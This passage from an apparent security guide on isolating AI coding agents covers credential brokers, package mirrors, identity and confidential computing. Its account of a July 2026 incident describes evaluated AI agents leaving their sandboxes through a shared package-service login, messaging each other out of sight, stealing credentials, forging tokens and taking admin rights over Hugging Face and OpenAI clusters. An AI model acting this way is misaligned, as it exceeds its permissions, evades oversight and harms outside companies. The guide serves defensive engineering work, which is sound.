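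These products let the company name each agent in its access rules and disable a single agent. They do not establish that the agent is behaving as intended, because the coding agent still presents a genuine identity if planted text redirects it. With Entra, the company should also avoid deriving all its agents from one blueprint, because a thief with that blueprint's credential could obtain tokens for each of them. Separate credential brokers can keep keys out of the agent's pod, but they also need a way to identify the agent.

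### One identity system or several?

Central identity makes everyday security much better. A company can cut off a departing engineer by disabling one account, require a hardware key for every login, and check one log for suspicious logins. At Hugging Face, the password to the internal database had none of these protections. It did not expire, and it was stored in an environment variable, where nobody records who reads it. A company that abandoned central identity would probably end up with many more such passwords.

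Disabling the engineer's account prevents new logins, but a service that checks tokens without contacting the identity provider may accept an old one until it expires. The Board recommends OpenID's Shared Signals standard, which lets an identity provider notify other services that a session has become risky. Both the provider and the service have to support it, and an attacker who controls the provider can stop the notices.

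Centralising identity means that one failure can defeat the bucket's access rules, the cluster's permissions and the engineer's review together. Splitting everything into separate identity systems would reduce that risk, but a small company would struggle to run several of them well, and neglected ones would be easier to breach.

The example company is better off keeping one identity provider for ordinary work but putting a few powers outside its control. Approving a production release, deleting backups and changing the identity provider's own settings should each require something the provider cannot issue or reset, such as a hardware key on a separately managed list. The company should give its agents their own trust domain and keep the logs of token exchanges with its other protected audit logs. It will also need emergency logins that work when the provider is down or compromised. Because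 these are powerful, long-lived secrets, the company should keep them offline and test them.

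## How does a breach cross from one layer to the next?

An attacker can get from an agent's sandbox to a company's cloud account without breaking every boundary on the way. The sandbox has to allow the network connections the agent needs to work, and the programs at the other end have their own credentials. An attacker who takes over one of those programs, or copies one of those credentials, can move into the next layer even while gVisor or the microVM works as designed.

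The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face has the fullest public record of any breach that crossed from one layer to the next. The agents involved were under evaluation at OpenAI and reached the internet through a package service that their sandboxes were allowed to use.

### What an allowed service adds to the sandbox

Suppose the example company runs a package mirror, an internal server that downloads software libraries from public registries and keeps copies. The coding agent's network rules allow connections to the mirror but block the registries. The agent can install the libraries its tests need, but hostile code in the sandbox cannot use its connection to the mirror to send source code to an address of its choice.

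The package mirror has looser network rules than the agent because it has to download from the internet. If hostile code in the sandbox takes control of the mirror, it can connect to anything the mirror can. This doesn't break the sandbox's network rules, since the code in the sandbox contacts only the mirror. The attacker also gains any logins the mirror stores for private registries and can change packages that other machines will install.

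The mirror is therefore part of the trusted computing base for the claim that the agent cannot reach the internet. It is also a large program with its own faults. OpenAI's package service was JFrog's Artifactory, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes that list eight Artifactory vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

A shared service can also connect sandboxes that should be separate. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many of its research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. In May, agents started using that credential to leave notes for one another, and the notes grew into a message board. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because the credential let them write files as well as fetch packages. In July, agents posted stolen Hugging Face credentials on a later version of the board, which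 made them available to the other agents.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents had used it to gain administrator rights over the service. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from that research environment. The example company could not easily do the same, because a coding agent must install libraries to run most test suites.

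The company can restrict the mirror instead. Each sandbox should have its own read-only credential for the mirror, and agent pods should have no route to its management interface. The company can also let the mirror contact only the registries it copies, so that an attacker who takes it over can't reach the rest of the internet. Even then, the attacker could send stolen data to a registry that accepts uploads from anyone, just as an attacker could use other organisations' storage buckets in AgentCore's Sandbox mode.

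### Permissions that the task does not need

An attacker gets every permission the agent's environment supplies, including the platform's defaults and any left over from earlier projects. That can be many more permissions than the agent's task requires.

The Hugging Face workers that process user-uploaded datasets had such a permission. According to OpenAI, the service-account token on one compromised worker could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With the credential in that secret, an agent could list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. A program that processes datasets has no obvious need for any of them.

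On another worker, a different agent obtained the node's temporary credentials. It could read the records of that node and its pod, but the cluster refused its requests for Secrets and for wider lists, as expected under the Node authorizer's limits. Both workers did the same job, but the agents gained different access because their credentials had different permissions.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that exposed service credentials enabled most of the intrusion once the attacker could run code. It recommends familiar remedies: minimal permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities.

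A credential can also enter a sandbox by accident. Daytona (2026), which sells sandboxes for AI-generated code, described a flaw in which its proxy passed a caller's login header into the sandbox. Anyone who stole the header would have gained all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes. The audit log would have shown ordinary activity, because the thief's requests carried a genuine credential. Daytona deployed a fix in under five hours, and its proxy now removes the header before passing requests into the sandbox.

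Developers' own computers have risky defaults too. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese article about Docker's series on coding-agent failures, describes three in Docker Sandboxes:

- The sandbox can use the developer's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs logins with them. Code inside cannot copy a key but can use it while the sandbox runs.
- The agent works on the developer's live files. It can change a build script or a Git hook, a small program that Git runs automatically, and the developer may later run it outside the sandbox.
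- Supported agents share a store of "skills", which each of them can change. A skill altered in one sandbox becomes input for the next sandbox that loads it.

The second default resembles what the security company Pillar Security found when it examined four coding agents. Code inside the sandbox escaped without breaking it, by writing files that tools outside later trusted. Docker addresses this in its own product with an option that gives the agent a separate copy of the project, but someone still has to review any scripts that come back from it.

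Some experimental evidence suggests that narrow permissions help even after a key leaks. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images containing decoy keys, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). All 100 images in the first round went to Docker Hub, a public registry. Bots used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute of publication and all of them within 15 minutes. Other users of the leaked keys eventually emptied the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts.

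In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to consume tokens. The researchers conclude that the scanners can tell restricted keys from unrestricted ones. These thieves wanted model usage that they could consume or resell, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who wants the example company's source code and finds a repository token that can read only that code.

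### How a credential broker works

A coding agent that builds and publishes a container image may accidentally include a key from its working files. The Stony Brook experiment suggests the company would have only minutes to react. A credential broker prevents this leak by keeping the key out of the sandbox.

NVIDIA's OpenShell, the software that runs the sandbox in NVIDIA's NemoClaw agent system, does this for calls to a language model. NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* (2026) describes the mechanism, which works like this:

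1. An operator stores the model API key in a provider record, outside the sandbox.
2. The agent sends its request to a local address, inference.local. The request does not contain the real key.
3. OpenShell intercepts the request on the host and adds the key from the provider record.
4. OpenShell forwards the request to the model provider, which receives an ordinary authenticated call.
5. The model's reply returns to the agent without the key.

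Hostile code can search all the files and memory in such a sandbox without finding the key, but it can still use the key by sending requests to the same local address. Planted text could make the agent send thousands of expensive requests, and the model provider would bill the company for them. The company therefore needs a spending limit as well as a broker.

In this arrangement, the agent contacts a single address, and the host's configuration determines which provider receives the request. A broker that adds keys for many services needs a rule about where each key may go, and must check it on every request. If the rule covers only the service's name, an attacker may be able to point that name to a different address.

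### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Docker's broker had roughly that flaw. It is supposed to replace a placeholder in the agent's request with the real key only when the request goes to an approved destination (Faisal, 2026, *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*).

Developers can add third-party agent kits, which are packages of settings for an agent. When a developer approves a kit, Docker records the domains that may receive the developer's API key. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), Docker did not check those domains again on later runs. An attacker who could publish an update to an approved kit could therefore redirect requests to their own server, and Docker would send the real key there without asking the developer again.

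Docker kept its promise that the key would never enter the sandbox, but the attacker received it anyway. The microVM played no part in this failure. Docker's log did not show that the broker had added a key to the request, so a theft would have looked like a legitimate connection.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw, CVE-2026-136998. Faisal reports that Endor Labs rated its severity at 8.2 out of 10. PCQuest lists thirteen affected services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, and says the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential. The published findings do not confirm widespread theft. The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. The new version enforces the approved destinations for both API keys and OAuth credentials.

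Docker had already tightened related checks in two releases that month, but neither closed this hole. According to the release notes for version 0.51.0, dated 3 November, custom secrets without a destination no longer work. Version 0.54.0, dated 16 November, used a stronger check on the services in a kit, and Docker warned developers that they might have to confirm existing permissions again.

To protect a key, an approval must cover the address that will receive the key, and it must lapse when that address changes. A company can also fix the version of each third-party kit and review updates before adopting them, as it would review a new software library. The broker should record every use of a key, with the destination, because a log of allowed connections would not have revealed this theft.

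### What a broker protects, and what its own breach exposes

The table compares keys stored in the agent's pod with keys held by a broker in two different places. It assumes that the broker checks destinations correctly and does not return keys to the agent.

| What happens | Keys in the pod | Broker on the same node | Broker on a separate machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text steers the agent | The agent can misuse the keys | The agent can misuse the keys through the broker | The agent can misuse the keys through the broker |
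| Hostile code copies everything in the pod | The attacker can use the keys from anywhere | The attacker gets no keys | The attacker gets no keys |
| An attacker controls the node | The attacker can copy the keys | The attacker can copy the keys from the broker | The attacker can send requests as the agent but cannot copy the keys |
| An attacker controls the broker | Does not arise | The attacker gets every key the broker holds for that node | The attacker gets every key the broker holds, perhaps for all the company's agents |

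A broker on a separate machine protects better against an attacker on the node, but it may become a more valuable target because it can serve more agents. The example company could run one broker for its coding agents and another for agents that handle customer data, each with only the keys its group needs. A shared administrator account for both brokers would undo much of that separation.

The broker also has to identify the agent making each request. If it accepts requests from any pod that can connect to it, an attacker in another pod can use the coding agent's keys without stealing them. If it identifies the agent by a bearer token in the pod, an attacker who steals the token may be able to use the broker from elsewhere on the network. That is still an improvement, provided the broker is not reachable from the internet and the token expires soon.

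If the broker decrypts the agent's traffic, as Gondolin's host process does, replacing the keys after a breach is not enough, because that would not undo anything the agent had already done because of a false reply.

### The July 2026 intrusion, layer by layer

OpenAI's report describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the work of many AI agents, which worked in separate evaluation runs and shared what they found. The previous account described a single agent, as Hugging Face had. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated with METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, and counts roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated. Both organisations accepted free use of OpenAI's models but took no payment from the company.

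Hugging Face published its own technical timeline on 27 July. The passage quoted by Schneier on Security covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July that Hugging Face could recover, though the real total may be higher. noze's daily breakdown puts 7,677 of the recovered actions, about 44%, on Saturday 11 July, when the agents moved into the clusters.

Fortune (2026) reports, based on Hugging Face's account, that most of the actions failed. The agents needed only one working credential among thousands of attempts to continue. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agents made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the change.

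| Layer | Boundary that failed | Credential that carried the access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research sandboxes | Separation between agents that used the same package service | One Artifactory login shared by many workloads | A message board where agents later passed on stolen credentials |
| A customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform | The customer's access control, since the application required no login | None | A place to run code outside OpenAI |
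| Hugging Face user accounts | Secrecy of tokens, which were in a public dataset | 14 users' credentials | Permission to write to the platform |
| Hugging Face's dataset workers | Limits on what an uploaded dataset could make a worker do | Production credentials available to the workers | Code running on 41 workers |
| Hugging Face's node | Separation between a worker's pod and its machine | Service-account tokens and access to the kubelet | Full control of at least one production node |
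| Hugging Face's clusters | Separation between clusters | A credential for the shared access-management tool | A list of about 54 destinations, and administrator rights in at least one cluster |
| Hugging Face's internal network | Network restrictions around the code repositories | VPN credentials | Further access to private data |
| Hugging Face's identity system | Secrecy of signing material | A forged token | Download of a private benchmark file |

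The agents used Modal in the attack without breaking its sandbox. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that a customer had published an endpoint that let anyone run code, and that nobody had compromised Modal's platform or isolation. The isolation protected Modal's other customers, but it could not stop the agents from using the customer's container to contact other companies.

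The access spread mainly through shared credentials. The Artifactory login let agents in separate sandboxes write to the same place. With the credential for the access-management tool, an attacker on one worker could reach many clusters. An attacker who controlled a dataset worker could not have used this route if each cluster had required a different credential and the worker could read none of them. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in a single worker pod to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

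Something similar happened inside OpenAI on 19 July, after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended. Agents using another unreleased model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage. They forged an administrator's token for Artifactory and later gained cluster administrator rights in OpenAI's managed Kubernetes service. From there, they obtained tokens for the company's secrets manager and its cloud identity service. OpenAI treats this as a separate incident that did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach.

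Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had detected it "earlier this week". OpenAI received an alert about unusual identity-related requests on 19 July and found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the last recovered action. The two companies then compared their findings. Credentials that OpenAI recovered from the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

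OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders investigating an outage found that someone had gained administrator rights over Artifactory, but cyber evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

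### How many clusters did the agents control?

Hugging Face first announced that the attacker had moved into "several internal clusters", while Delinea reports that the shared credential eventually gave unrestricted rights over most of them.

OpenAI's summary is narrower, reporting administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and the creation of a privileged pod in another. But its detailed chronology mentions a pod in a further cluster and ends by describing administrative and host-level access across "multiple" Hugging Face clusters. The chronology also describes one stage as both "administrator-equivalent" and "read-only", terms that are hard to reconcile unless the agent could view everything but change nothing.

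The companies may be counting different things. Hugging Face could test what each stolen credential allowed, while OpenAI could confirm from its agents' records what they had done. A credential might have given full control of a cluster that no agent changed. That would explain some of the difference, but neither company publishes a list of clusters to check this against.

The larger count is more useful to the example company. If an attacker holds a credential that gives administrator access to ten clusters and uses it on one, the company still has to treat all ten as exposed until it can show otherwise. So before any attack happens, it should count the clusters that accept each administrator credential.

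The reports also differ on how forged tokens were used. Hugging Face saw them used only on the attacker's own private datasets, whereas OpenAI says a 731 MB benchmark file was downloaded from "a user's account". These could be the same event, since the agents worked through accounts whose tokens they had found, but the published reports do not confirm it.

### Do agent sandboxes address the wrong threat?

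These cases support a serious objection that sandboxes get too much attention. Docker's microVMs did not prevent its broker from giving away keys, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face relied heavily on valid credentials. PCQuest concludes from the Docker flaw that isolating an application does not necessarily protect the identities it depends on. On this view, a company should spend its next month on permissions rather than a stronger kernel boundary.

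Docker's *17,600 Actions* treats agent security as a problem of the whole system and says of the July incident that "the permitted service was the escape path". Docker sells sandboxes, so it has a reason to blame something other than the sandbox. OpenAI's account supports Docker's point about the package service, but it also describes clear failures of isolation. On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights in the virtual machine around their sandbox. Ten days later, agents used a published kernel vulnerability to get from a container to its node.

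OpenAI responded by requiring a microVM for every workload in that research environment and, at first, blocking all outbound network access from those workloads. The microVM requirement would have been unnecessary if credentials and permitted services had been the only problem.

Isolation also restricted the agents where it held. When one of the agents that controlled their virtual machines tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent had to find a flaw in the package service. Every extra step gives a defender another chance to detect the breach, though OpenAI missed several of those chances.

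Docker makes the same case on a smaller scale in its analysis of a flaw in the code editor Cursor, as described by @IT. An attacker's code running inside the sandbox does not find the developer's private key files, because the home directory is outside the boundary. Without a sandbox, the code could search every file the developer can read, including credentials for unrelated projects.

A misled agent therefore starts with the credentials and services that its isolation lets it reach, and permissions determine how far it can go from there. The example company already runs its agent in gVisor, so it would probably gain more from limiting what the agent's three credentials allow and securing its package mirror than from adding another kernel. A company that runs agents in ordinary containers on unpatched nodes should fix the isolation first.

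## Can confidential computing protect the agent from a breached host?

Confidential computing can stop an attacker who controls the node from reading the agent's memory, which neither gVisor nor an ordinary microVM can do. With some extra work, it can also keep the repository token and model API key from a cluster administrator. It does not protect against planted text or stop someone with a forged token from reading the storage bucket.

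### How the processor keeps the host out

In a *confidential virtual machine*, the processor's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The key stays inside the processor, so the host's software never has it.

The main versions of confidential computing for servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) describes how TDX works. Each virtual machine has its own temporary encryption key. If the host tries to read the machine's private memory, the memory controller returns a fixed pattern. If the host writes there, the processor detects the change when the virtual machine next uses that memory. The host still schedules the virtual machine and assigns its memory, but only through the TDX module, a protected program that Intel signs.

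If the example agent runs in a TDX virtual machine, an attacker on the node who reads the memory page holding the model API key gets only the fixed pattern.

The trusted computing base for the agent's secrets therefore no longer includes the host's kernel, the hypervisor or the node's administrators. It still includes the processor, its firmware and the manufacturer that signs it. It also includes all the software inside the virtual machine, known as the guest, including the unreviewed code that a coding agent runs there every day. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum (2024) point out in *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* that encrypted memory does not protect data from an attacker who is already inside the guest, for example through an unpatched flaw in a container image.

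### Attestation, from measurement to secret

An attacker who controls the cluster could start the agent in an ordinary virtual machine and wait for the company to send it the keys. Attestation lets the company check the machine first, in four steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the guest starts, the processor's trusted firmware computes a hash of the software and settings it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes.
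2. **Signed report.** The guest requests a report that contains the hash, the firmware version and whether debugging is on. It adds a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old report, and a public key of its own. The hardware signs the report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. **Verification.** A verifier outside the guest checks the signature and compares the contents with values that the company has approved.
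4. **Release.** If they match, a key broker sends the secret, encrypted so that only this guest can read it.

Red Hat (2026) describes Trustee, open-source software that carries out verification and release. It can hand over decryption keys, credentials or confidential settings.

A company that accepts any genuine signature learns only that some real processor started some software. To learn more, it has to keep its approved values up to date, with the correct hash for each version of its guest image and a minimum firmware version that includes the latest patches. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), which covers a firmware flaw, gives the minimum safe version as 0x5 on one processor series and 0x1D on an older one. A verifier that required 0x5 everywhere would accept unpatched machines from the older series.

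If the verifier, Trustee, runs in the example company's cluster, an intruder with cluster administrator rights can add the hash of a malicious guest to the approved values. The company should run Trustee under separate administrators, preferably in another account, with logins that the main identity provider cannot reset. The company also has to patch it. In August, Intel (2026) fixed a flaw that could make its verification library leave out details a customer needs to judge a platform.

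### Why a good report can't vouch for the agent's behaviour

Suppose the agent's guest passes attestation at 09:00 and reads a ticket with planted text at 09:30. If the company repeats the check at 09:31, the guest passes again, because the agent's program has not changed. The program gave the model the text of the ticket, as it always does.

Some systems also measure programs that start later. This could reveal an unexpected tool, but a coding agent constantly writes and runs new programs, so the company has no list of approved hashes to compare them with. Attestation can establish that the company's agent received the repository token, but the company still needs narrow permissions and independent review to limit what the agent does with it.

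### Confidential Containers on Kubernetes

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that uses Kata Containers to run each Kubernetes pod in its own confidential virtual machine. On OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, one line naming the runtime class kata-cc turns this on for a pod, according to kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026). The node needs a processor that supports confidential virtual machines. The example company would also have to change its admission policy, because the ready-made one accepts only the runtime class "gvisor".

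Confidential Containers draws its trust boundary around the pod and a few helper programs. It treats everything else as untrusted, including the hypervisor, other pods and the control plane. Some cloud providers instead sell confidential *nodes*, which encrypt the memory of a whole Kubernetes node. These protect the node from the provider's hypervisor, but the kubelet is inside the boundary and still runs commands from the control plane, so a cluster administrator can still enter the agent's pod.

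In Confidential Containers, the guest rather than the node downloads and unpacks the pod's image, so an attacker on the node cannot alter the test runner there. The company can sign the image, or encrypt it and have the key broker release the decryption key after attestation.

### Why the guest has to refuse some commands

Kubernetes still needs to start and manage containers inside the guest. A program on the host called the Kata shim sends the commands for this to the Kata agent, which is a management program in the guest, not an AI agent. If the Kata agent carried out every command, a cluster administrator could open a shell in the container and print the API key. Memory encryption would not prevent this, because the shell would run inside the guest.

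Red Hat's *Kata agent policy support for CoCo* gives this as the reason for a policy inside the guest that defines which operations the Kata agent may carry out. For the coding agent, the company might allow the approved image to start but refuse new shells, and would then need another way to debug the agent.

The policy reaches the guest through the untrusted control plane, so an attacker could try to swap it. Edgeless Systems, which makes the confidential container manager Contrast, describes how attestation prevents this. When the node starts the guest, it sets a field to a hash of the guest's startup settings, including the policy, and the signed report includes that field. The guest checks the settings against the hash. If an attacker changes both the settings and the hash, the guest starts, but the report no longer matches the approved values and the guest receives no secrets.

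Edgeless Systems also lists gaps in Contrast's policy checks. The host can start containers in any order, leave some out, or omit environment variables, the named settings a program reads when it starts. It can also change most mounted volumes, including those with settings files and Kubernetes Secrets. An attacker could therefore leave out a companion container that filters the coding agent's traffic, or alter a file that contains the location of the agent's package mirror. The company running the agent should build important settings into the measured image and make the agent stop if the filter is missing.

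Tools in the control plane can make deployment easier without being part of the trusted computing base. CNCF (2026) recommends this role for Kyverno, which can add the right settings to each pod automatically. The application's owner still has to verify the images and the pod's configuration through attestation.

Even with a strict policy, a cluster administrator can:

- delete the pod or prevent it from starting
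- change its network rules and record its encrypted traffic
- read ordinary Kubernetes Secrets, which the cluster stores outside the guest
- issue a workload token in the agent's name

The company should therefore move the repository token and model API key out of ordinary Secrets and into the key broker. Confidential Containers also supports sealed Secrets, which the cluster stores encrypted and the guest decrypts.

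The workload token is harder to protect because the control plane still issues it and the kubelet delivers it, and both are untrusted. The company could protect the bucket's contents by encrypting the files before storing them and releasing the decryption key only to an attested guest.

### What a breached host can still see and change

The host can stop the agent at any time. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum list denial of service among the things confidential computing does not prevent, because the host controls whether the guest runs.

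An attacker on the node can also see which servers the agent contacts, when, and how much data it sends. A long series of model calls followed by a large upload to the code host probably means the agent has finished a substantial change. The contents stay encrypted on the network, but the code host and the model provider can read what they receive.

The host can no longer change a failed test result to a pass in the agent's memory, but it can still tamper with inputs from outside the guest. For example, it can answer an address lookup with its own server's address. The agent will reject that server if it checks certificates properly, but an unencrypted download has no such check.

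A host can sometimes work out a guest's secrets from how the guest uses memory, even though it cannot read the contents. Hornetz and colleagues tested this with language models running in TDX virtual machines. Software first splits a prompt into tokens, usually on the main processor rather than the GPU, and the words in the prompt affect which parts of memory the software uses. By watching these accesses, the host reconstructed prompts that were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar for Gemma 3.

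*TDXRay* (2026) reports responses from both vendors. According to Intel, software inside the guest can prevent such leaks by following the company's guidance. AMD classes the techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. *TDXRay* tested only Intel hardware. It also presents a slower tokeniser whose memory accesses do not depend on the text. It considers the slowdown acceptable but argues that a lasting solution needs hardware changes.

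This attack would not work on the example agent's node, because the model provider splits the agent's prompts into tokens on its own machines. The attack matters more to a company that runs its own model.

### When the model runs beside the agent

A company can keep its prompts from an outside model provider by running a model on its own GPUs. But on an ordinary GPU, the host can read the prompts and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). NVIDIA's H100 and some later GPUs have a confidential mode that blocks this access and encrypts data moving between the GPU and the confidential virtual machine. The GPU produces its own attestation report, so the verifier has to check that report as well as the processor's.

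NVIDIA publishes a design that combines these GPUs with Confidential Containers. One use is to run a proprietary model on a customer's machines. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner defines the approved software and the conditions for releasing the model's keys, but gets no access to the customer's databases or platform logs. The customer decides what data may enter and never receives the unencrypted weights.

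A company in this position sends its source code to serving software that it may not be allowed to inspect. Attestation can confirm that the software is the version both sides approved, but not that it handles prompts well. The company should use network rules to limit where the software can send data, although an intruder with administrator rights on the cluster can change those rules.

### What it costs in speed

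The memory controller encrypts data in hardware, so ordinary computation slows down only a little. Disk and network traffic usually slows down more, because the guest has to move that data through memory it shares with the host. On a GPU, the overhead comes mainly from transferring data to and from the CPU.

In published benchmarks, language models generally lose less than about 10% of their throughput, both in TDX virtual machines and on the H100. The loss on the GPU shrinks with larger batches and longer inputs. These figures are weak evidence of how much compiling and testing code would slow down, so the example company should time its test suite here too.

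Starting a pod also takes longer, because the guest cannot rely on the node's copy of the image and has to download its own, then wait for attestation. Keeping a pool of pods ready can hide much of this delay.

### Firmware flaws published in 2026

The protection depends on complicated firmware, and researchers keep finding faults in it. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, describe a joint review by Google and Intel in 2025. According to CRN's *Intel*, one flaw let a malicious host switch a virtual machine into debug mode while moving it to another computer, which exposed all its decrypted data. The host could do this after the virtual machine passed attestation. Intel patched this and four other vulnerabilities. The team also found 35 less serious weaknesses and possible improvements.

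The table also lists flaws from Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. An attacker needs control of the host to exploit any of them, and confidential computing is supposed to protect against such an attacker.

| Published in 2026 | Technology | What an attacker on the host could do |
|---|---|---|
| February | Intel TDX | Read a guest's decrypted data by switching it to debug mode |
| April | AMD SEV-SNP | Change how the processor routes memory requests, and so read or alter a guest's data |
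| April | AMD SEV-SNP | Make the hardware that handles devices write into a guest's memory |
| August | Intel TDX | Bypass attestation checks, access restricted registers or decrypt guest memory |

Google says it has fixed the April and August flaws on its own servers. Intel (2026) rates one of the August advisories as high severity. A company that owns its servers has to install such fixes itself. Every customer should have its verifier reject older firmware where the attestation report shows the version.

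AMD gave a low severity rating to StackWarp, a flaw in SEV-SNP, but the researchers who found it told SecurityWeek that attackers could use it to steal keys and passwords and take lasting control of a guest. Patches for the affected server processors had been available since July 2025. The researchers' description is more useful to the example company, because the purpose of buying confidential computing is to stop a breached host from stealing secrets such as the repository token.

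### Physical attacks on memory

In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the motherboard. All three work against SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine.

| Study | Equipment and cost | Affected processors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham) | Custom interposer, under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on systems with DDR4 memory | Read and write access to memory that SGX protects; a breach of SEV-SNP's protection |
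| WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue University) | Interposer built from second-hand electronics, up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 | Theft of a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail (the same universities and a private company) | Interposer and old test equipment, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, all with DDR5 | Theft of an Intel attestation key; theft of signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

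Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the interposers for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says earlier work had estimated the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. KU Leuven gives the price of the Battering RAM hardware, and The Hacker News (2025) reports which technologies it affects. SC Media reports how long WireTap takes.

These attacks require physical access to the machine. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). An intruder with a stolen cloud login cannot install an interposer, though a dishonest data-centre technician might.

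However, an attacker can use a stolen attestation key on machines other than the one it came from. Chuang and colleagues used one to sign false reports for software running with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a GPU report from a different computer. An attacker who controlled the example company's cluster and held such a key could run the agent's pod on an unprotected machine and receive the repository token from the key broker.

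The manufacturers reply that physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel did not plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Intel offers an integrity mode on newer processors that gives some additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption of current processors through an update, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

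AMD also considers a different physical attack out of scope, one that could let someone run their own code on the processor's security chip. It has since made an exception for that attack, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists firmware updates for it.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a large cloud with guarded data centres. It is much less reassuring for a company that rents servers from an operator it knows little about, or that chose confidential computing because it distrusted the operator. Chuang and colleagues found that several blockchain services had this problem, since they used the technology to avoid trusting whoever owned the hardware.

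The example company can reduce the risk by having its verifier accept only processors that its cloud provider is known to own. Intel says platform owners can identify their machines through certificates, and Chuang and colleagues suggest restricting secrets to listed processors in physically secure places. The verifier would then reject a forged report from an attacker's own server, but an attack inside the provider's data centre could still succeed.

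### The six attacker positions, before and after

The table covers the case where the company has moved the coding agent from gVisor to Confidential Containers with a strict policy. Separate administrators run the verifier and the key broker, which releases the repository token and model API key after attestation. The company has not yet encrypted the files in the bucket.

| Attacker position | Before | After |
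|---|---|---|
| Code inside the sandbox | Can use the agent's three credentials; has to break gVisor to reach the node | Can still use all three; has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the node |
| The node | Can read and change everything in the pod | Can stop the agent, watch its traffic and use its workload token, but needs a hardware or firmware flaw to read its memory |
| The cluster | Can enter the pod, replace it and take its credentials | Can delete the pod and issue workload tokens; a replacement pod gets no secrets from the key broker |
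| The customer's cloud account | Can read the bucket, copy disks and take over nodes | Can still read and change the bucket; gains the other two credentials only if the account also controls the verifier or key broker |
| The provider's systems | Can read the agent's memory from the physical machine | Needs a hardware or firmware flaw, or a physical attack, to read memory; can still stop the agent and may be able to read the bucket |
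| The identity system | Can impersonate engineers and approve merges | Can still do both; may also control the verifier if its administrators use the same login |

Confidential computing helps most against an attacker on the node, and next most against one in the cluster. The company could get part of this protection more cheaply by putting an ordinary credential broker on a separate machine. The broker would not hide the source code and prompts in the agent's memory, so the case for confidential computing depends mainly on how much harm their theft would do.

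## Where should an agent be placed?

Confidential computing limits what an attacker can read on a breached host. A company can also run the agent on separate hosts from its most important systems, so that a breach of those systems does not expose the agent. Wherever the agent is placed, it shares some administrators with the rest of the company, and some failures will affect both.

Suppose the example company runs *production*, the systems that serve its customers, on the same cluster as the coding agent. It has six main options, from the most shared to the least:

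1. Leave the agent in the production cluster, on the same nodes as other pods.
2. Reserve some of that cluster's nodes for agents.
3. Give the agents their own cluster in the same cloud account.
4. Put the agents' cluster in a separate cloud account, whose administrators log in through the company's identity provider.
5. Use a separate account whose administrators also have separate logins.
6. Rent sandboxes from an outside provider.

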